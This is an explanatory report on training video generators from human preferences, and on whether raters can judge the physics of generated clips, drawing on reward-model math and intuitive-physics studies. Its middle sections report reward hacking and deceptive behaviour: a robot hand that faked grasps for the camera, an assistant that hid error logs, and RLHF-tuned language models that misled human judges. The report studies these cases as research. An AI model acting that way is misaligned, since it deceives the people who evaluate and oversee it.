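# Can human raters supervise the physics of generated video?

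## How video models learn from human preferences, and what counts as correct physics

Video generation models make short clips from a written description, a still picture or both. Developers first train them on very large collections of video. Many then tune them on human judgment. People watch two clips and mark the better one, and further training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of clip they chose. Each recorded choice is called a preference label. These labels suit matters of taste, but they are a less obvious way to teach a model how objects fall and collide or how liquids pour, because people misjudge some kinds of motion and the labels include their mistakes.

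### From noise to a clip

A text-to-video model produces a clip from a prompt, such as "a ball drops from a shelf onto a wooden floor". An image-to-video model also takes a picture, usually as the first frame, and continues the scene from it. *Video Generation Models* (Li, Gu et al., 2026), a survey of how developers tune these systems, describes both tasks as sampling. The model has learned a probability distribution over videos given the prompt, and each run draws one video from it, so two runs on the same prompt produce different videos.

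Most current systems are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. In Google's Veo, one network compresses video into a smaller numerical form and a second learns to remove noise from that form, according to *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025). To make a clip, Veo starts from random noise and applies the second network repeatedly until a video emerges. *Cosmos 3* (2026), the technical report on NVIDIA's model family, explains that in image-to-video generation the given frame stays clean and the model denoises only the frames after it. No step in this procedure calculates a force or an acceleration. A ball in a generated video falls as it does because balls in the training videos fell in roughly that way.

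Generated videos can be long and polished. MAGI-2, which the Chinese company Sand.ai released in November 2026, makes high-definition clips of 4 to 30 seconds with sound, according to *视频生成模型 MAGI-2 正式发布* (杨, 2026).

Developers tune a model after this main training because the training teaches it to resemble its data, and much of the data is poor. According to Li and colleagues, an untuned model tends to reproduce the average web video, with its motion blur and static scenes. It also favours small movements, since less motion leaves fewer chances for a visible mistake. Developers can also tune a model without preference labels, through supervised fine-tuning, which trains it further to imitate selected examples. NVIDIA used this method to specialise the image-to-video version of *Cosmos 3*, with examples that included 1,000 hand-picked videos and about 20,000 synthetic clips.

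### From choices to a score

Some developers have raters compare clips. In *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), professional annotators watched two clips made from the same prompt and marked "A wins", "tie" or "B wins" separately for visual quality, motion quality and how well the clip matched the prompt. Other developers choose criteria to suit their product. *Avatar V* (2026), on a model that makes video avatars of people, describes a platform where more than 100 freelance annotators compare clips on whether the person stays recognisable, expressions look natural, and sound and picture match. None of these criteria is explicitly about physics, though motion quality comes close.

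In a hypothetical comparison, the prompt asks for a ball to drop two metres to the floor. In clip A the ball lands after 0.64 seconds, as it would on Earth, but the picture is grainy and the floorboards flicker. In clip B the ball takes 0.9 seconds to land, and the picture is sharp and warmly lit. The rater picks B. The rater may have missed the slow fall, thought it looked about right, or noticed it and still preferred the clip. In all three cases, the label is that B beat A for this prompt.

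A reward model turns such labels into a score for any clip, including clips that no person has watched. It is usually a vision-language model (a network that processes pictures and text together) with a small extra layer that outputs a number. Developers commonly fit it with the Bradley-Terry formula, a statistical model of paired contests:

$$P(B \succ A \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,B)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}}$$

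Here $x$ is the prompt, and $A$ and $B$ are the two clips. The sign $\succ$ means "beats", so the left-hand side is the probability that a rater picks B over A for that prompt. The reward $r(x,B)$ is the score that the reward model gives clip B as an answer to the prompt, and $r(x,A)$ is the score for clip A. The constant $e$, about 2.718, raised to the power of a score is always positive, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. Dividing top and bottom by $e^{r(x,B)}$ shows that only the gap between the scores matters:

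$$P(B \succ A \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,B) - r(x,A)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half.

Suppose the untrained reward model scores clip A at 0.4 and clip B at 0.1. The formula then gives the rater's choice, B, a probability of 43%. The training loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, here 0.85, and training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss over all the pairs. If the scores end at 0.2 for A and 1.3 for B, the probability rises to 75% and the loss falls to 0.29. The loss depends only on the two scores and the rater's choice, not on the fall time. The reward model could have raised its score for warm light, for slow falls or for both, and it would fit this label equally well. More pairs can distinguish the effect of warm light from that of slow falls, but only if raters also see slow falls in dull light and proper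 falls in warm light.

The score also has no fixed zero. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. So a reward ranks clips against one another, but no particular score means that a clip's physics is correct. One clip can score higher than another even if the ball falls too slowly in both.

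Allowing ties does not fix this, since a tie can mean that both clips are equally good or equally bad. Liu and colleagues extended the formula to cover ties (with their settings, two clips with equal scores have a two-in-three chance of a tie), which helped the reward model distinguish real preferences from toss-ups. They also had the same annotators rate each clip from 1 to 5, and found that a reward model fitted to the comparisons predicted preferences better than one fitted to the ratings. People can often say which of two clips is better even when they would give both a 4. Comparisons are therefore a good choice if the aim is to predict what people prefer.

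### From a score to a tuned generator

With a reward model in hand, developers train the generator to score well without straying far from where it began:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big(r(x,y)\big) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the generator being trained, $y$ is a clip it makes, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and clips. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the generator from before tuning. The KL term measures how far $\pi_\theta$ has moved from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the generator near the kind of clip on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from producing only a few high-scoring clips.

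A common way to maximise the reward is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The generator makes several clips for one prompt, and training makes clips like those that score above the group's average more likely. For example, if four new clips of the falling ball score 1.4, 1.1, 0.3 and 0.0, the average is 0.7. Training then makes the denoising steps that produced the top two clips more likely and the steps that produced the other two less likely. If the reward model has learned to give slower falls higher scores, the generated balls will tend to fall more slowly as training continues, until the penalty for drifting from the original generator outweighs the gain in reward.

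Direct preference optimization, or DPO, drops the separate reward model and trains the generator on the pairs themselves. Rafailov and colleagues got there by solving the objective above. The best possible generator $\pi^*$ multiplies the frozen copy's probability for each answer by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and divides by a normalising sum $Z(x)$. Turned round, that gives the reward in terms of the generator:

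$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The sum $Z(x)$ runs over every possible answer, so computing it is hopeless. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so it cancels. For the ball, what remains is a loss that needs no reward model:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(B\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(A\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A\mid x)}\right)$$

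At the start, the generator and its frozen copy are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls as the generator makes clip B more likely, and clip A less likely, than the copy does.

Rafailov and colleagues worked with language models, where the probability of a finished answer is easy to compute. That probability is not easy to compute for a diffusion model, so Liu and colleagues use denoising error instead. They add noise to both clips and have the generator and the frozen copy each predict how to remove it. The loss falls when the generator's error is lower than the copy's on clip B, and also when it is higher than the copy's on clip A. In the invented pair, clip A has the right gravity, and training pushes the generator away from it.

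Both routes are in use. *Diffusion-APO* (2026) takes the direct one, arguing that video still lacks robust reward models that reflect a consensus. Skipping the reward model removes one source of error, but raters can still make mistakes, and the generator can still learn the wrong feature of the winning clips.

### Plausible motion and correct motion

Clip B shows why physical plausibility and physical correctness need separate definitions. Plausibility is how physically right a video looks to a viewer, while correctness is how closely the motion agrees with physical law, whether or not any viewer can tell. Preference labels can at best measure plausibility.

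Some developers say they are aiming for plausibility. *PhysAlign* (2026) presents a method for making motion in image-to-video models look more plausible to human observers, and warns against using it in place of precise simulation. Scoring guides often apply the same standard. *Coda-DaVinci* (2026) uses a five-point physics scale that gives its top mark to a clip with "no meaningful visible physical error", and notes that plausible static scenes can score highly.

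Physical errors themselves fall into three groups, which differ in what a viewer would need in order to catch them.

**Glitches** are violations that a person can point to in the video. The checklist in *SemComp-Bench* (2026) includes rigid objects that melt or split without cause, objects that vanish, and objects that react before anything touches them. *Physion-Eval* (2026) lists a dropped plate that stays whole and cut food that merges back together. In the ball example, a glitch would be the ball sinking through the floorboards. To catch a glitch, a viewer needs to pay attention and have ordinary experience of solid objects, but doesn't need to measure anything.

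**Wrong speeds and accelerations** are harder to see, because every frame can look fine on its own. An object that falls from rest through a height $h$ in time $t$ has an effective gravity of $2h/t^2$. In Clip B, the object falls two metres in 0.9 seconds, which gives 4.9 metres per second squared, half the Earth's value. To catch that by eye, a viewer has to judge the height of the shelf and how long the fall takes, and know how the two are related. The clip could also be a real recording of the drop played at 71% of its true speed, which would show exactly the same fall. Software can check such motion without a viewer. NewtonRewards, one of the methods that Li and colleagues survey, estimates velocity from the movement of pixels between frames and tests it against Newton's laws.

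**Ignored hidden properties** arise when the right motion depends on something no single frame reveals, such as mass, friction or viscosity. A table-tennis ball and a golf ball can look much alike but should bounce differently. In *PhysicsLENS*, Milkey, Sagar and colleagues (2026) tested this with four image-to-video models and pictures of robots at work. One prompt said the tea in an ordinary teapot was thick, like molasses. All four models produced a plausible pour that ignored this, and the clip in which the tea ran like water was rated the most plausible. Across 119 clips with a stated hidden property, annotators found 47 plausible, but 34 of those did not follow the property.

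One model, MAGI 4.5B Distill, supplied 21 of the 34, often by keeping the robot nearly still. Without it, the share is 13 of 26, with one clip per prompt and model. The scoring form also explains part of the gap, since the plausibility scale covered only visible physics and a separate scale covered the stated property. Separating the two was still useful, because annotators could see that the tea was too thin once the form included a question about it. A rater asked only which clip looks better may never think of it.

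### When looks are enough

For entertainment, preference labels may well measure nearly the right thing, because the audience is the final judge of a film or an advertisement. Directors slow falls down on purpose, and a ball that falls at half gravity does no harm if it pleases the viewer.

Robotics is different because generated video stands in for the real world. Developers use video models to produce training material for a robot's policy (the program that turns camera images into movements) and to test a policy without running the robot. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *GroundedDream* that a convincing clip can still be wrong about whether a grasp holds. For example, an object may snap into the gripper before any contact. A policy trained on such clips can learn movements that fail on the real robot. When Liu, Zhu and colleagues trained a video model to match recorded robot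 runs more closely, policies trained inside it succeeded 12 percentage points more often on a real robot than policies trained inside the uncorrected model. The corrected model also produced better images, so better physics may not explain all of the improvement.

Video models do not need perfect physics to be useful for training and testing robot policies. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), policies trained on generated data did about as well as policies trained on the same amount of real data. The Gemini Robotics Team ran eight versions of a policy inside Veo and ranked them accurately, although success rates were lower inside the model than in reality. *RoboWorld* (Jeon and Ye, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 between results from generated and real tests. According to the survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a test's rankings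 need to track real-world performance, and realism alone does not ensure that they do. An error that hurts every policy equally does not change the ranking. However, *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a policy may exploit a flaw in the model. If objects in the video jump the last centimetre into the gripper, a robot that always stops a centimetre short will pass the test.

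## What rater errors do to a trained model, in theory

A rater may have missed the slow fall in clip B, misjudged it or forgiven it. The label is the same in all three cases, but each needs a different remedy.

### Three ways a label can favour wrong physics

An error is unnoticed if the rater does not see it, as when a ball takes 0.9 seconds to land instead of 0.64 and the rater never thinks about the timing. More visible errors can also be missed. Li and colleagues point out that most reward signals are based on a single judgment of the whole video, so they often miss small local faults such as sliding motion or objects that sink into each other. Raters would notice some of the errors they miss if they watched a slow-motion replay or were asked directly about the fall.

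A rater with a mistaken expectation looks closely but has the wrong idea of correct motion. Someone who thinks a ball should take about a second to drop two metres will mark clip A down because the ball seems to fall too fast. Replay does not help, because looking more closely makes this rater reject clip A more reliably.

An outweighed error is one that the rater sees but forgives because the clip is better in other ways. If the rater only picks the better clip, the form doesn't record that they saw the error. A separate question about physics can capture this.

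Reward models also introduce errors that don't come from raters. *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing* (2026) reports that an existing reward model gave frozen clips higher motion-quality scores than genuine ones, whereas 25 raters rejected clips with suppressed motion. A developer can fix this kind of error by making the reward model agree more closely with its raters, but if the raters are wrong, closer agreement only makes the model reproduce their mistake more accurately.

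### Why random errors average out

People also make mistakes that have nothing to do with the clip, such as pressing the wrong button. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), an early paper on training neural networks this way, allows for these mistakes by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. Suppose attentive raters pick the better of two clips 80% of the time. That figure falls to 77% if a tenth of all answers are random and to 65% if half are, but the better clip still wins given enough labels.

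Reward models for text can tolerate many labelling errors. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), accuracy on a standard test was 80% with a quarter of the training labels randomised, 76% with half and 72% with three quarters. Accuracy fell to about chance only when every label was random.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that, roughly, rater errors are harmless if they are independent and follow the same distribution for every option. The learned reward then ranks options by their average score across raters. Errors about physics break the second condition because their size depends on what the clip shows. For example, raters are more likely to miss a slow fall than a vanishing ball. Text labels have a similar problem. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in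 one large human dataset are noisy, and notes that disagreement is typically higher on complex or ambiguous prompts.

If a systematic error shifts the probability of a choice by $\delta$ in a share $f$ of the labels, the overall probability shifts by $f\delta$, regardless of how many labels there are. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, use this formula with invented numbers to explore a hypothesis about stressed raters, but the formula applies to any consistent error.

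### How many raters have to notice

The two clips can show where the balance tips. Suppose that clip B, despite its wrong physics, looks better than clip A by 0.5 on the Bradley-Terry scale. A rater who notices the error subtracts 2 from B, which leaves A ahead by 1.5. Clip A therefore wins with probability $\sigma(1.5) = 0.818$ if the rater notices and $\sigma(-0.5) = 0.378$ if not. When a share $p$ of raters notice, the overall probability is

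$$P(A \succ B) = 0.818\,p + 0.378\,(1-p)$$

This reaches one half when $p$ is about 0.28. Below that, the labels favour the wrong clip.

Suppose 10% of raters notice the error, and clip A therefore wins 42% of comparisons. Collecting more labels makes the wrong result more certain, because clip A's chance of winning the majority by luck falls from about 30% with 11 labels to about 6% with 101 and less than one in a million with 1,001.

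The threshold moves a long way when the numbers change:

| B's advantage in looks | Penalty from a rater who notices | Share who must notice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | any share above zero |
| 0.2 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 28% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 21% |
| 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 2 | 72% |
| more than 2 | 2 | no share is enough |

Labels help most when the two clips look equally good, because even a few observant raters then tip the result. Developers can therefore make labels more useful by pairing clips of similar visual quality. Harsher raters help less, because even if everyone who noticed the error rejected clip B, about 20% of raters would still have to notice it for the correct clip to win. In the last row, every rater can see the error and the wrong clip still wins, which is purely a case of the outweighed error.

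Mistaken expectations further increase the share of raters who must notice the real error. If 20% of raters think that clip A falls too fast and subtract 2 from its score instead, that share rises from 28% to 42%.

A minority of raters with good reasons can also be outvoted. Suppose 10% of raters notice the error and consider it fatal, and so subtract 10 from B's score. Averaged over all raters, B then scores 0.5 below A, yet it still wins 56% of comparisons, because each label records only which clip the rater preferred, not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that this is a general property of the method, because the learned reward ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule based on how often each option beats the others. In their example, a college-admissions chatbot learns to leave out a grant for low-income students because most of its users are well off and slightly prefer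 to read about something else.

### How tuning amplifies the errors that raters miss

If 10% of raters notice, a reward model that fits the labels exactly puts clip B ahead by 0.32. In the best possible generator under the tuning objective, the ratio of B-like clips to A-like clips grows by a factor of

$$e^{(r(x,B)\,-\,r(x,A))/\beta}$$

Suppose the untuned generator makes both kinds of clip equally often. With the penalty strength $\beta$ at 1, the tuned generator makes B-like clips 58% of the time, the same share as in the labels. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 amplifies the raters' modest preference and raises that share to 96%.

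*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a general version for language models that agree with a user's false beliefs. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model against a reward learned from people's choices. In the paper's analysis, tuning makes an unwanted trait more common exactly when the trait goes together with high reward in the untuned model's output (formally, when its covariance with the exponentiated reward is positive). Generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest score has a similar effect. The size of the change also depends on how varied the output was to begin with, so tuning can't amplify slow falls in a generator that never produces them.

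In theory, tuning a video generator on human ratings makes the errors that raters see and dislike rarer. Errors that raters miss are not penalized, and they become more common if they tend to appear alongside things raters like, such as sharp pictures or warm light. The errors left after tuning are therefore more likely to be the kind that raters miss. This can happen without anyone intending it, and without the generator having a model of the rater.

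OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the method of Christiano and colleagues, gives an early example in which people judged video of a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. Depth is hard to judge from one camera angle, and the clips in Christiano and colleagues' experiments lasted only one to two seconds. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to see.

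That remedy changed what the evaluators could see. Christiano and colleagues also collected new labels throughout training, and found that this kept the robot from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. New labels only help when people can recognise the bad behaviour once it appears, so they don't correct a false grasp that people approve every time.

### When the rater sees only part of what happens

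Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, turned the robot-hand problem into a theorem. Let $G(s)$ be the true value of a sequence of events $s$. The rater sees only $O(s)$, such as a log file or one camera view, and from it forms a belief $B(s' \mid O(s))$ about how likely each possible sequence $s'$ is. To the rater, the events are then worth

$$G_{\mathrm{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

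Even with unlimited comparisons, ordinary RLHF maximises $G_{\mathrm{obs}}$, which measures how good the events look to the rater. $G_{\mathrm{obs}}$ is the average true value of everything the rater thinks may have happened.

The theorem compares a system that only looks best to raters with one that is actually best but looks worse. It assumes that raters always see the same thing when the same events occur. The system that looks best must then show at least one of two faults. In deceptive inflation, it looks better because raters overestimate it more than the truly best system. In overjustification, raters underestimate it less than the truly best system, but it achieves less because it trades real value for a better appearance. In one of the paper's examples, a software assistant hides error messages, so a failed installation leaves a clean log. The result also covers direct preference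 optimization.

If raters cannot tell a slow fall from a correct one, and slow falls come with prettier pictures, the tuned generator shows deceptive inflation because it makes slow clips that raters overrate. If raters think correct falls look too fast, the generator shows both faults, because it makes the overrated slow clips and no longer makes the correct clips that raters underrated.

The theory fits video imperfectly, because a log file leaves out events that happened, whereas a generated clip has no events beyond those it shows. The rater sees every pixel but has no way to measure them. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, extend the theory to cover this case. They treat a judgment as a weighted sum of features and allow the rater to be wrong about a feature even when nothing is hidden. An unnoticed error and a mistaken expectation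 both give the rater a wrong value for a feature such as "falls at the right speed". An outweighed error comes from the weights, so even a perfect account of the rater's beliefs would not correct it.

Lang and Forré propose treating feedback as a judgment of what the rater believed had happened. If a developer knows that the rater thought the hand was holding the ball, the approval counts in favour of holding the ball. Lang and colleagues tried a version of this in four toy cases where ordinary RLHF failed, and it produced the best behaviour in three, one of them by luck. They also prove that different reward functions can produce identical labels even if the developer knows the rater's beliefs exactly. If a fall of 0.64 seconds and one of 0.9 seconds look the same to every rater, no number of comparisons between them will reveal which one the raters would want.

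### A test on language models

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for the effect in practice in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They tuned language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then gave people three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. With a reward model trained on general preferences, tuning raised approval of the story answers by 9.4 percentage points but barely changed their correctness. People accepted 70% of wrong answers after tuning, up from 47%, and 48% of wrong programs, up from 30%. The wrong programs written after tuning contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually check for. Models tuned on true correctness misled people far less often.

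A later review, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on the story result. It reports that the code cut the stories so short that about 86 to 88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer, and that the reward model never saw the story. The reviewers fixed both problems in one of the three setups and switched to a newer language model. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during tuning, and the gaming of the reward disappeared, though they did not repeat the study with human judges. Wen and colleagues replied, in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, that real evaluators do not have time to check long texts either.

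The disputed setup is informative for video because of its flaw. Like a judge who has not read the story, a rater who cannot time a fall lacks information needed to judge correctness. The corrected run suggests that tuning can improve correctness when the reward contains information about it.

### If visible and invisible errors share causes

The errors that raters miss may have the same source as the errors they catch, though they have been treated as separate so far. A ball that sinks through the floor and a ball that falls at half speed could both result from a model's poor internal representation of how solid objects move. Training that removes the first error might then also correct the second, even if no rater noticed it.

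According to the covariance result of Shapira and colleagues, tuning reduces slow falls only if they are correlated with low reward among the untuned generator's clips. Suppose half of those clips contain a glitch that lowers their reward, and slow falls occur in 60% of the clips with glitches and 30% of the clean ones, or 45% overall. Tuning that removes every clip with a glitch reduces slow falls to 30%. If slow falls are equally common in both groups, tuning doesn't change how often they occur. If slow clips have fewer glitches, because slower motion creates fewer chances for error, tuning makes slow falls more common. At the extreme, it can produce motion collapse, where hardly anything moves.

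Some evidence suggests that video models represent physics better than their clips show. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) finds a clear signal of physical plausibility in the internal states of video diffusion models, even when the clips they generate break physical laws. Tuning might only have to make the clips reflect that signal. But the paper also cites evaluations in which larger models still failed at basic mechanics outside their training data and imitated the nearest familiar example. If a model works by imitation, tuning could remove its glitches one by one without changing how long objects take to fall.

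Results from language models are more encouraging. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), training on easy questions gave 70 to 100% of the improvement that training on hard questions did, though the benefit could shrink when the difficulty gap was large. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) trains an evaluator on easy tasks, where human supervision is reliable, and uses it to improve answers to harder ones.

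In both cases the hard tasks had no human labels. But video raters judge whole clips, so when a rater correctly rejects a clip for a glitch, the label can also reward a slow fall in the winning clip. A developer could match the text experiments more closely by tuning a generator only on pairs in which one clip has an obvious glitch and the two otherwise look equally good, then timing the falls in the clips it generates.

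## Laboratory experiments on how people judge motion, collisions and liquids

The theory leaves open how many people notice a given physical error and how many have the wrong idea of correct motion. Psychologists have studied both questions for decades, in a field called intuitive physics. Most of their experiments use drawings or simple animations of balls, pendulums and wheels, so the percentages don't transfer directly to generated video. But the experiments show which kinds of motion people judge well. They also show that someone who predicts a motion wrongly can still recognise the right one on a screen, which is all a rater has to do.

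### Where people expect a ball to go

In 1980 Michael McCloskey, Alfonso Caramazza and Bert Green asked 47 students to draw how a ball would move once nothing was forcing it along a curve. The right answer is a straight line, because an object with no force on it keeps its speed and direction. The Christian Science Monitor's *Naive physics* reported at the time that a third of the students drew a curved path for a ball leaving a C-shaped tube, 51% for a spiral tube, and 30% for a ball that had been whirling on a string. Thirty-two of the 47 had taken a physics course. In interviews, some said the tube or string gives the ball a curving "momentum" that slowly fades, which resembles the medieval theory of impetus.

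Familiar objects help. When experimenters describe the spiral as a garden hose, people correctly predict that the water will leave in a straight line.

A ball dropped by someone who is walking keeps the walker's forward speed and lands well ahead of the point where it was released. In *Intuitive Physics*, McCloskey, Washburn and Felch (1983) found that many people think it falls straight down. They trace the belief to perception, because people see the ball's motion relative to the walker, and relative to the walker it does fall straight down. Camera movement could therefore affect how a rater judges such a clip, since a correct fall looks vertical when the camera follows the walker and curved when the camera stands still.

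In five experiments, Hecht and Bertamini (2000) found that up to half of participants wrongly believed a ball keeps speeding up after it leaves the thrower's hand.

### Judging mass from a collision

Mass is a hidden property, but a collision reveals something about it. If two objects $a$ and $b$ meet head-on with velocities $u_a$ and $u_b$ and leave with velocities $v_a$ and $v_b$, conservation of momentum gives the ratio of their masses:

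$$\frac{m_a}{m_b} = \frac{u_b - v_b}{v_a - u_a}$$

When two objects collide, the one whose velocity changes less is heavier. Some psychologists proposed that people perceive the ratio of the two masses directly, since the motion contains all the information they need.

James Todd and William Warren tested the idea in 1982 with animated head-on collisions. *On the Origins of Dynamical Awareness* (Gilden, 1991) reports that, for the bounciest objects, people identified the heavier one at least 89% of the time when both were moving before impact. They did worse when one object started at rest. They were accurate if the moving object was heavier, but if it was lighter, they often picked it as the heavier one. Later researchers replicated this error many times and named it the motor object bias.

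Gilden argues that people use two rules of thumb: the faster object after impact is lighter, and an object that bounces back is lighter than what it hit. The rules sometimes conflict. Suppose a ball moving at 10 units per second hits a resting ball head-on and no energy is lost:

| Mass of moving ball to resting ball | Moving ball afterwards | Resting ball afterwards | "Faster is lighter" | "Bouncing back is lighter" |
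|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | forward at 3.3 | forward at 13.3 | right | does not apply |
| 2 to 3 | back at 2 | forward at 8 | wrong | right |
| 1 to 4 | back at 6 | forward at 4 | right | right |

In the middle row, the heavier ball shoots away while the lighter one creeps backwards. Gilden points out that people disagree most in this range, where the moving ball is somewhat lighter than the ball it hits.

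Gilden and Proffitt (1989), in *Understanding Collision Dynamics*, tested the explanation with discs that could also collide off-centre. In the first experiment, 24 students each judged 48 collisions, and in half of them a panel hid the moving disc until impact. When the moving disc was heavier, students correctly judged which disc was heavier 87% of the time with the whole event in view and 94% with the approach hidden. When it was lighter, they were right 60% and 42% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Seeing the approach helped mainly because it made it obvious when the moving disc bounced back.

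A second experiment with 12 students set the two rules against each other. Accuracy was 83% when only one cue stood out and pointed to the right answer, and 62% when both stood out and conflicted. According to Gilden, the students always said that the masses were very different in the conflicting cases, rather than compromising between the cues, but could not agree as a group on which disc was heavier. In other collisions, the experimenters kept the mass ratio constant and changed how far off-centre the discs met, but the students' estimates still followed the ratio of the speeds.

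A rater who doesn't know the masses of two colliding objects may miss an error in their speeds. If a struck ball moves away too fast, the rater can conclude that it is light. Many pairs of exit speeds are correct for some ratio of masses, so the rater can tell that they are wrong only by knowing the masses some other way, such as by recognising a bowling ball and a beach ball.

### Bounce and weight

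Gilden also reanalyses a 1987 experiment by Warren, Kim and Husney in which people rated the bounciness of animated balls. Physicists measure bounciness as elasticity, the speed just after a bounce divided by the speed just before it. A viewer could work out the same number from heights or durations:

$$e = \frac{v_2}{v_1} = \sqrt{\frac{h_2}{h_1}} = \frac{t_2}{t_1}$$

Here $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the heights the ball reaches before and after the bounce, and $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the times it spends in the air on successive bounces. The experimenters hid parts of the animation so that only one kind of information was visible. Ratings correlated strongly with elasticity (0.87) when participants saw only the heights, but did not correlate significantly when they saw only the speeds near impact or only the durations.

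Even the good result was partly due to the task, because the ratings fit the ratio of heights better than its square root. Gilden's interpretation is that people simply compared how high the ball rose. Paulun et al. (2025) suggest that people may combine several features, such as the height ratio and the number of bounces, which would make their judgments more robust. If Gilden is right, a rater would notice a ball that bounces higher each time, but could miss one that rises to believable heights at the wrong speed.

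Viewers also infer weight from motion, for example when a person in a clip picks up a box. In 1981, Runeson and Frykholm asked people to estimate the weight of a box by watching someone lift it. Gilden reports that the average estimates rose almost exactly in step with the true weights when the lifter was a woman, but that individuals varied widely. For every extra kilogram in the box, one viewer's estimate rose by about half a kilogram and another's by one and a half. In a later study by Geoffrey Bingham, lifters wore arm braces that kept their wrists still, and the true weights then explained less than 21% of the variation in people's estimates. Viewers seem to rely on signs of effort, which a video model could imitate without getting the weight right.

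### Liquids

The best-known experiment on liquids is the water-level task, which the psychologist Jean Piaget devised for children. The experimenter shows people a drawing of a tilted container and asks them to draw the water's surface. The surface should be horizontal, but many adults draw it at an angle.

People find displacement harder to judge. Proffitt and Kaiser (1991), in *Observer Properties for Understanding Dynamical Displays*, describe a puzzle in which someone takes a heavy bolt from a toy boat floating in a fish tank and drops it into the water. The water level ends up lower than before, but most people say it returns to where it was. The bolt displaces its own weight of water while it is in the boat, but only its own volume once it sinks. A 78-gram steel bolt, for example, displaces about 78 cubic centimetres of water in the boat and about 10 on the bottom. University students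 answered almost perfectly when a question about displacement involved only weight or only volume, but did no better than chance when it involved both.

People are better at predicting how liquids flow. In *Modeling human intuitions about liquid flow with particle-based simulation*, Bates, Yildirim and colleagues (2019) asked people where liquid would end up after running past solid obstacles. They compared the answers with a rough simulation that treats liquid as interacting particles. The simulation matched people's predictions better than simple rules or neural networks did, including how the predictions changed with the liquid's viscosity. People therefore do have expectations about thick liquids, and the annotators who accepted watery "molasses" in *PhysicsLENS* probably did so because the tea looked ordinary, which made a thin pour plausible.

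### How finely people judge gravity

A slow fall follows the same path as a normal one, so only its timing is wrong. Jörges, Hagenfeld and López-Moliner (2018) measured how well people detect such differences in *The use of visual cues in gravity judgements on parabolic motion*. Participants watched two balls fly through the air, one after the other, and said which was under stronger gravity. To tell reliably, they needed the two to differ in gravity by between 13% and more than 30%.

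In the two-metre drop, gravity that is 13% too weak lengthens the fall from 0.64 to 0.68 seconds, a difference of about one frame of ordinary film. Gravity that is 30% too weak lengthens it to 0.76 seconds. Clip B has half the Earth's gravity, well beyond that range, so raters who had to pick the clip with weaker gravity would probably pick correctly.

Motion is also harder to judge when the size of the scene is unclear. Smith, Battaglia and Vul (2018), in *Different Physical Intuitions Exist Between Tasks, Not Domains*, note that a pendulum on a plain screen could be short and close or long and far away, and that the two would swing at different rates. Their model of human judgment therefore treats uncertainty about distance as uncertainty about the strength of gravity. Similarly, the 0.9-second fall in clip B would be correct for a shelf four metres high. The wooden floor and ordinary furniture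 make a shelf that high unlikely, but a rock falling down a bare cliff has no familiar objects around it to show its scale.

### Recognising motion that people cannot predict

In *Judgments of natural and anomalous trajectories*, Kaiser, Proffitt and Anderson (1985) used the curved tube again and asked people to choose the ball's correct path from several. Some saw still pictures of the paths, and others saw the ball move. Adults chose the correct path more often when they saw the motion. No man in the moving version preferred the kind of path impetus theory predicts, though some women still chose a curve. Asking people to imagine the motion while they looked at the still pictures did not help.

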